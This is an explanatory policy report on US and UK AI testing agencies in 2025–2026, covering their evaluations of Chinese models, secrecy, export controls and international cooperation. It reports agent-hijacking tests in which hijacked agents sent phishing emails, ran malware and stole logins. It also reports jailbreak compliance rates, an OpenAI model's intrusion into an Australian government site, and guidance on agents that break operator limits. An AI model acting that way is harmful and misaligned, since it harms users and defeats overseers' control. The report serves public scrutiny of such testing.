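The center already did national security work under Biden, whose administration set up the center's taskforce of experts from defence and other departments in November 2024. Its new task was to report on who was winning the competition, in addition to measuring dangers.

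The agency's new name almost kept the word "safety". Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included it and an early draft of the press release that left the responsibilities largely unchanged. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick said that week that he wanted somebody in government to be able to answer questions such as "Is this a safe model?", though he added that the government would not regulate. The missing word is therefore poor evidence that anyone had decided to give up on safety, and the added tasks are better evidence of a change because staff have to spend time on them.

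Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also said the main role looked "more or less the same". All three were judging a press release, before the center had done much under its new instructions.

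### Two more changes of name

In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on measurement. NIST now describes the group's focus as "AI innovation and adoption". The group's work will include promoting AI technology developed in the United States, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

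The consortium has six task groups. One still covers chemical and biological security, and another is to build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A third has "bias" in its title, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the group will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, so that analysts can use language models. None of the six groups has loss of control as its main subject. It is hard to say what safety work was lost because, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out, NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

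The center's third name, which includes "Super Intelligence", matters least. NIST still lists the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word on the center's page, with "AI" changed to "SI". NIST also retitled its old topic page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence* (2017). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government has adopted the term, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Because the change also reached the Pentagon, it isn't evidence of anything specific to a testing office in the Commerce Department.

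### Testing Chinese models

The center's series on Chinese models is the clearest example of how a new purpose can change what gets tested. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The center began with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had become popular worldwide that January. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025.

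The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks. Some were public, and the center built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

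DeepSeek did much worse on security. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets someone else's AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models. In the center's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. Another set covered jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

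The remaining findings concerned the market and politics. An American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

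Four more NIST evaluations followed in under ten months: *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the center carried out with the UK institute.

| Model and developer | Published | What the testers measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
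| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics; censorship; downloads | Strongest Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models; agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning; cost | About 8 months behind the US frontier; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
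| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | General and cyber capability; agent hijacking; safeguards | Level with a US model from December 2025; public hijacking attacks never worked; never refused to help develop exploits in 10 tasks |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Cyber capability only | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models; finished it once in ten attempts |

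The center uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to express a gap in months. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. The center finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into ratings on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To get the gap in months, the center looks up when American models first reached the Chinese model's rating.

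DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. On the center's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks were also protected against contamination, meaning that a model has seen the answers in training. These precautions make the center's estimate more believable than DeepSeek's, though it is still an average over the skills the center chose to include.

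### Were the comparisons fair?

In a personal blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the first evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and that the government was using fear to protect American companies from free, open models. He has a point about the backdoors, because Lutnick had told the center to look for them in adversary systems and the center's summary of findings mentions none.

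Critics have stronger grounds to object to the choice of comparison. The claim that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one small American model, and seven months later V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most of the benchmarks, by as much as 53%. For that second comparison, the center excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is sensible and the center published it, but a comparison with a single product is weak evidence about which country's AI is the better value.

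Security comparisons have a subtler problem. The center tested the American closed models with the additional protections their makers run around them, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran the bare model on its own servers. It acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. This is the right comparison for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and builds on it, because the company gets only the bare model. It is less informative for someone who uses Z.ai's service.

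The political test is narrower still. It measures agreement with Beijing's talking points, so a model could repeat Washington's and still get a perfect score. Both governments had said publicly that their agencies would stay out of arguments over speech. Kyle ruled out work on bias, and Lutnick denounced censorship. But American testers still checked models' answers for political slant, provided it was slant toward Beijing. This is the best evidence in the record that whether an agency studies a risk can depend on who is thought to be behind it.

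Mixing safety with market competition also makes the safety results easier to dismiss. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains careful tests of whether a model helps with dangerous biology, but it also reports Z.ai's revenue ($105 million in 2025) and market value (about $65 billion). A reader in Jakarta or São Paulo who wants to know whether the model is safe may reasonably wonder whether the assessment was written to win customers rather than inform them.

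Still, as far as anyone has shown, the security flaws in the DeepSeek evaluation were real, and Hartford's accusation fits Lutnick's press statement better than the measurements. A propaganda center would hardly have reported that V4 Pro was a bargain or that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. The UK institute separately estimated the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, which agrees well with the American estimate of four months for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking, so without the center, the many people around the world who download the model would have known less about its dangers. A rival's agency can serve the global goal here because the developer's own government and investors have less reason to look for faults.

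The Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro evaluations are harder to defend as safety work because neither tests safeguards. They measure how capable the models are and how far behind China is, which is useful to officials deciding how fast to race. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the V4 Pro evaluation, so the work has reached Congress.

The published series also makes the center look more preoccupied with China than it probably is. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with frontier developers, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Outsiders see little of that work. But the center renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, so its tests of American models also follow the restated purpose.

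### What happened to risks without an enemy

Research on loss of control continues in Britain, though it would have dwindled at both agencies if the third step had been completed. In July 2025, five months after the change of name, the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research into making AI systems act as people intend. Canada's agency and several companies joined. The institute's own scientists also still work on oversight and control. Kyle had allowed for this work by naming the models themselves as a possible source of danger, and the institute's much larger budget means it can add a team on crime without displacing the one on control.

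The American evidence is more surprising, since none of the six tasks mentions loss of control. On 16 October 2026 the center published guidance on incidents in AI training and evaluation. It did so with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. National Law Review describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are meant mainly for organisations that let AI agents work on long tasks with little supervision.

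The guidance concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator set. If an attacker tricked the agent, or somebody deliberately built in a backdoor, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. The guidance therefore addresses a risk that no person deliberately causes, even though two of the three agencies that wrote it are security agencies.

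The word "demonstrable" may explain how this work fits the mandate. In June 2025 an official could have set loss of control aside as speculative, but not after an OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government website. Lutnick's list of risks begins with "such as", so staff could add to it without asking for a new mandate. The work also began before that incident became public. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May 2026, tied the work to a passage in the Action Plan about limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail", which can happen without China's involvement.

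The guidance covers how companies should handle an agent that misbehaves, which fits a security mandate more easily than research into why agents misbehave. Developers are asked to share reports voluntarily with the center and the NSA, so the center will learn more about these incidents if companies cooperate. It is unclear how many of its staff will work on them, and headcounts by topic would be better evidence about the third step than the mandates or the publications.

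## Secret test results and restricted access to models

An agency can study the right dangers and still protect nobody abroad if its government keeps the results secret or stops foreigners from using the models. The American government did some of both in June 2026. Officials who think of test results as a national asset rather than public knowledge need a reason to release them, and few people in a small testing office will risk their jobs to supply one. A company can ordinarily sell its software to anyone unless a law forbids it, but a government that also regards models as an asset will want a say in who gets them.

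### Who loses when a result stays secret

Keeping test results secret does the most damage when they are kept from the developer. An agency's testers might find, for example, that a new model can break into a hospital's network and that a certain wording gets past the safeguard against this. Testers usually tell the developer first, because it gave them access and only it can repair the safeguard. If they tell it nothing, or too little to reproduce the problem, the flaw stays in a product sold all over the world.

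The agency may share its test results with its own country's intelligence services. They can warn banks and power stations, work out how an enemy would use the model, or adopt the methods that testing uncovered. If the services keep their own findings from the agency, its testers may pass a later model with a weakness the services already know about. Allied agencies use the results to check their own work. Without them, allied staff may spend months building a test that already exists, or miss the flaw.

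The public usually gets the least detail about test results. This includes hospital managers in countries with no agency, researchers who might spot a mistake in the test, and voters who want to know whether their government acted. Publishing results also puts pressure on developers who would rather not pay for expensive repairs. A secret result can still help people abroad if the developer fixes the problem, but they have to trust that it did.

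### How the US center stopped publishing

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the US center test their new models before release. Within a week the announcement's web page had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order.

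That account comes from unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. They also said the White House had told the center to take down the May announcement. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross's work and the administration's cooperation on AI.

The article links the halt to growing concern about national security, but it also describes a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that the center was already doing, and some saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control. A national security memo from the same period mentions security officials in its section on AI threats and leaves out the center. Security concerns and a desire for control could both have motivated the halt.

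If the halt was meant to last only until the new rules were ready, the center could have resumed publishing in August, when the order's last deadline passed. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described it as having stopped publishing its research.

That description is a little too broad, because the center still published work on Chinese models and general practice. In July it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, one of Kimi K3. In October the center and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on incidents. None of these publications assessed an American model, but outsiders had seen little of the center's work on American models even before June, so for those models the halt mostly formalized an existing practice.

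Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. The June halt is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the center and give it more resources. However, a company can support more funding for a testing agency and still prefer that it keep its findings private.

Congress began asking questions before August, the date the Associated Press gives. On 26 June the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, about the reported halt. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with a narrower complaint. According to the committee's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he objected that the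 center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's own AI Action Plan had assigned this work to the center. But the plan called for publishing the evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to publish none. The gap may also predate the June instruction, since the center's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had already concentrated on capability and cost.

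By November, the center's staff were reporting informally to the White House. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and promised to investigate AI policy, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, their committee chairs will be able to demand documents as well as write letters.

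### What Britain published in the same year

The UK institute kept publishing results on American models. It reported, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to break into the institute's simulated company network. Security managers in any country can use that result to decide how urgently to strengthen their own networks, and it doesn't show hackers how to break in.

A developer may be less bothered to learn that its model is very good at hacking than to learn that its safeguards have holes. The institute finds such holes too. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered but none that the US center did.

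The American testers may have made findings that don't appear in these documents, since the developers write them and decide what to include. Transformer describes the testers' technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and the center may have passed on its findings in confidence. Still, an American hospital that wants an independent government view of an American model is more likely to find one in Britain.

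### How much of a report needs to be secret

An agency that published every step of a successful attack could help the criminals it was worried about. Discovering a new way into a network may take skilled people months, but following a published account of it may take an afternoon. Defenders also need time to repair their systems, and some never do.

Harmless facts can also become dangerous when combined. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office made a version of this argument when it removed its public reports from its website in 2026. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable but hard to limit, because almost any fact could go into a profile. The office withdrew even reports that had been public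 for years, despite a legal duty to publish its annual reports online. Critics suspected the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny while it asked for record spending.

Secrecy is also easier to defend for a missile than for a commercial chatbot, because the commanders of the soldiers who use the missile can read the secret report. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, who cannot be informed of the test results unless the report is made public.

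An agency can separate the dangerous parts of a report from the rest:

| Part of the report | How it could help an attacker | When an agency could reasonably publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and the test conditions | Hardly at all | Immediately |
| What the model achieved, and how often | Shows which model is worth stealing or misusing | Usually immediately |
| Wording that gets past a safeguard | Anyone can copy it | After the developer fixes the safeguard; perhaps never for an open-weight model |
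| Unrepaired flaws in other companies' software | Opens real networks | After most users have installed a repair |
| Steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Saves the attacker research | Probably never |
| The test questions | Very little, but developers could train models on the answers | After the agency retires the test |
| Whether the developer fixed a problem | Not at all if the fix works | As soon as it is fixed |

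The danger to the public justifies withholding the method, sometimes for a long time, but rarely the main result. A government in a race has another reason to withhold the result, because rivals could learn from it how good the government's best models are, but that reason concerns advantage over other states rather than public safety.

Tests of AI agents make the separation harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking only the final outcome can miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent might book the right flight after doing something it shouldn't have. An outside expert needs a record of every step to judge the test properly, but in a hacking test that record is also what an attacker would most like to have. An agency has good reason to keep it off the internet, but much less reason to withhold it from trusted testers in an allied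 country.

### The executive order of June 2026

The order of 2 June put security officials in charge of many of these decisions. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). In late May the White House cancelled a signing ceremony at short notice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, had objected, and that Trump said he didn't want to obstruct America's lead over China. The final order gives the government up to 30 days.

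The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the new system. It works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
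3. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who may use the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that nothing in this part authorises requiring a licence or advance permission.

The order places the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government would see the model before those partners as well as before the public. News reports generally described the 30 days only as a period before public release. The order doesn't mention foreign safety agencies or name the US center, although it requires the agencies involved to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, the center's parent body.

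The classified tests cover only cyber skills. Being excellent at designing pathogens, or prone to escaping its operators' control, would not qualify a model. The center tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the new system does not add to that testing. Officials are to share the cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not provide for publishing them.

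The administration also kept the framework itself secret. It met its August deadline but had not disclosed what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much the industry had influenced it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

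The argument about dangerous information hardly applies to the framework, because rules about who tests a model, and for how long, don't help anyone attack a network. Officials might have good reason to hide the exact score at which a model qualifies, since a developer could tune its model to score just below it, but they could publish the rest.

The order offers other countries more through its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, and companies can join voluntarily. Its job is to divide up the search for software flaws so that teams don't interfere with each other, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and distribute the repairs. Companies in many countries use the same software, so these repairs could also protect users outside the United States.

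Until those repairs are ready, the clearinghouse will hold information about unfixed flaws. The NSA, which advises on the clearinghouse, is also a spy agency, so such flaws can be useful to it. The order sets no deadline for telling a software company about a flaw, and it does not specify whether foreign users will receive repairs at the same time as American users. How much the clearinghouse improves global safety depends largely on those two decisions.

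### How Washington restricted three models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory permission for new models, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

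The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed for a limited group of users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Such controls can apply inside the country because the law can treat giving technology to a foreign employee as an export. They can also apply when a company's software sends requests to the model without anyone logging in.

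Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

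Anthropic argued that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic didn't claim the safeguards were perfect, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

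Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem because its main product had just gone offline. The government may also have known something it chose not to share. But if officials had found a serious flaw, telling Anthropic so little delayed the repair. Secrecy kept the details from the developer, which almost any approach to safety would inform first.

The US center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer reports that those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the controls ended after nearly three weeks and that customers began to regain access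 on 1 July.

OpenAI's case left even less of a public record. Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August that the company had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, MeriTalk reports. According to Transformer, the administration first delayed the model and then approved it. The limit may have been the right precaution, but the public has little evidence of what danger the officials saw or what changed their minds.

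The senators worried that developers would overcorrect if they had to guess what officials wanted. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days. In the longer run, they wanted Congress to set out the rules in a public law, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

### What the security powers gain and what they cost

The June directive took two models off the market almost at once. The center's scientists could not have done that, however alarming their results. If a future model could shut down hospitals across several countries, people in all of them would benefit from an order delaying it, even if the officials who issued the order were thinking only of Americans.

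Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, thinks the government needs this kind of power. He welcomed the June order but told reporters that voluntary frameworks are not enough. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The company therefore objected mainly to how officials had used their power and the evidence they had relied on.

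Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict access by nationality. A criminal with an American passport may be more dangerous than a security engineer at a German hospital, but the directive barred only the engineer. The directive worked like a safety recall because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have complied and kept selling to Americans. Foreign defenders would then have lost a tool for finding vulnerabilities in their networks, while anyone who stole the model, or misused it from inside the United States, could still have attacked them.

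Foreign customers can also switch to models from other countries. The five senators warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without warning. The best Chinese open models are only months behind the best American models in cyber skills, and some have weak safeguards, as the center found with GLM-5.2. Three weeks without Fable 5 probably drove few customers away permanently, but a company planning years ahead might reasonably worry about another directive.

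Foreign safety agencies have no good substitute for a restricted model, because they need to study that model itself. The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Read literally, the directive covered the institute's British staff, and Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for them. The directive also covered any foreign engineers at Anthropic who worked on the safeguards. Some of the people best prepared to investigate the reported jailbreak therefore lost their right to use the model on the day the government acted on the report.

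## How cooperation between the agencies weakens, and what survives

An agency that can't use a foreign model may still learn about it from an agency that can, but only if the two measure it the same way. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on any one attempt. An agency that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. An agency that allows ten attempts and counts a single success as a pass will report about 65%, because the chance of ten independent failures is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Both have measured correctly, but a minister who compares their reports may conclude that one of them made a mistake. The agencies can prevent this by agreeing beforehand how many attempts and how much time a model gets.

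Agencies can also warn each other. In a case like the OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government website, the victim may see only an unexplained intrusion, while someone in the developer's country knows which model was responsible and how to stop it. The warning will arrive late if the two governments haven't already agreed on whom to call and what is serious enough to report.

Agencies find it hardest to jointly produce findings that a rival government will believe. If the agencies of two rival countries ran a test together, or each could repeat it, neither government would have to take the other's word for the result. Such findings could do more than any of the agencies' other work to ease the fear that drives a race. So far the agencies have done a fair amount of joint work on methods, much less on warnings, and almost none on findings that the United States and China could both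 trust.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Meeting | Who took part | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; scientists should write an international report on the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed a statement on safety science; China did not | Their agencies would work together on research and testing |
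| San Francisco, November 2024 | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | A mission for the new network of agencies; over $11 million for research on AI-generated content |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed, including China and India; Britain and the United States refused | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| San Diego, December 2025 | The network's members | A new name for the network, with Britain as coordinator |
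| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries signed, including Britain, China and the United States | Voluntary aims, mostly about spreading access to AI and its benefits |

China signed the Bletchley declaration, but on the summit's second day a smaller group of governments met the leading developers without China to discuss testing models before release. Mostly the same governments signed the Seoul statement six months later. The decision to do the practical work without China therefore dates from the Biden and Sunak governments, before either the US or the UK agency dropped "safety" from its name.

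At the Seoul summit, 16 companies also promised to publish how they would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, although the Chinese government's safety researchers had no part in the network that the other governments were planning.

The network first met in San Francisco two weeks after Donald Trump's election victory, with the American agency as host and first chair. Its members had a joint plan for research and testing, but no treaty, joint budget or duty to share anything, so each government could reduce its part without breaking a promise.

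In Paris three months later, Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement, but for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech and said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The statement had little to do with severe risks, so refusing to sign it is weak evidence of a retreat from safety work. A better sign of American priorities was that the delegation left out the American agency's staff, as Reuters reported before the summit.

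In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes most of what the members had done together. It also suited a US government that disliked the word "safety" but wanted to shape technical standards, and it may have helped keep the US in the network. But a group that exists to improve measurement has no obvious role when one member discovers an emergency in another member's country.

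Two months later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration was not binding. The declaration had about three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley but contained less about severe danger, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how well governments cooperate on safety.

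### What the agencies learned by testing together

The American, British and Singaporean agencies led the network's first joint exercise, which used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They compared how members tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a text. Although these are not the abilities governments fear, testing them let members compare methods without handling dangerous material.

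A later exercise, led by Singapore, came closer to a safety test. It tested two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large from France and Gemma 2 from Google, in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with violent or non-violent crime, some tried to extract private information or copyrighted material, and some used jailbreaks. A second AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who spoke the language checked its judgments.

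The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's agreement with the human reviewers also varied by language. An agency that tested only in English, or relied only on an AI judge, could therefore have passed a model whose safeguards failed for people in Nairobi or Hyderabad. Literal translation was also a problem, because a request that is plainly criminal in one country can sound harmless or make no sense in another. No single national agency is likely to have the speakers needed to find all these problems. The joint testing is the clearest benefit the network has produced for people outside the richest countries.

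Nine of the network's ten members took part in that exercise, and the published list of participants does not include the United States. The same nine took part in a third exercise, on AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Its organisers cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores, because agencies had little experience of evaluating systems that take many steps.

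These exercises were easier because they used models that anyone can download, so each agency could run them itself without approval from a developer or government. In July 2026, the American and British agencies jointly assessed Kimi K3, another model that anyone can download. Their partnership also survived the White House's request in September that American developers withhold their newest closed models from the UK institute, but the request showed that one partner could suspend the partnership without the other's consent. Allied agencies currently cooperate most smoothly on models that neither government can withhold.

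### Why China is outside, and what that costs

China's counterpart to the agencies is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which introduced itself to foreigners around the time of the Paris summit. It links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes it a useful research partner. But sharing confidential results with it would be awkward, because a foreign agency could not easily tell who would see them.

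The risk of espionage is the most concrete reason for keeping China out of the network. A test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon contains questions about building one, and a hacking test reveals which attacks the testers know. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese scientist in the network might be unable to refuse if an official asked what she had learned there. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to the American and British agencies, which also work closely with their governments' intelligence services. The National Security Agency, for example, has a role in American testing.

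Distrust over export controls has done as much damage. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, and four attendees described the talks to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to the controls, which Beijing sees as an effort to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This suspicion was understandable, since Washington was limiting China's supply of advanced chips at the time.

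China's absence harms other countries most when its developers release models for anyone to download. If testers find a flaw in a closed model after release, the company can fix it for all users, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model. The American center had no agreement with Z.ai and tested GLM-5.2 only after its release, when it found that the model never refused to help develop exploits. Testing before release would have been more useful because Z.ai could still have changed the model. Western agencies have formal access to the developers that can most easily correct their models after release, but hardly any to several that cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

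Exclusion also encourages China to build its own international groups. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. It began with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly poorer countries, along with Russia and Brazil. Pax Silica, a rival American-led group with 26 signatories, aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. The editorial compares the two to Cold War alliances but concedes that the comparison is loose. Some governments evidently see no contradiction in buying American technology while discussing AI's risks with China. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance days after signing a Pax Silica declaration.

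### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

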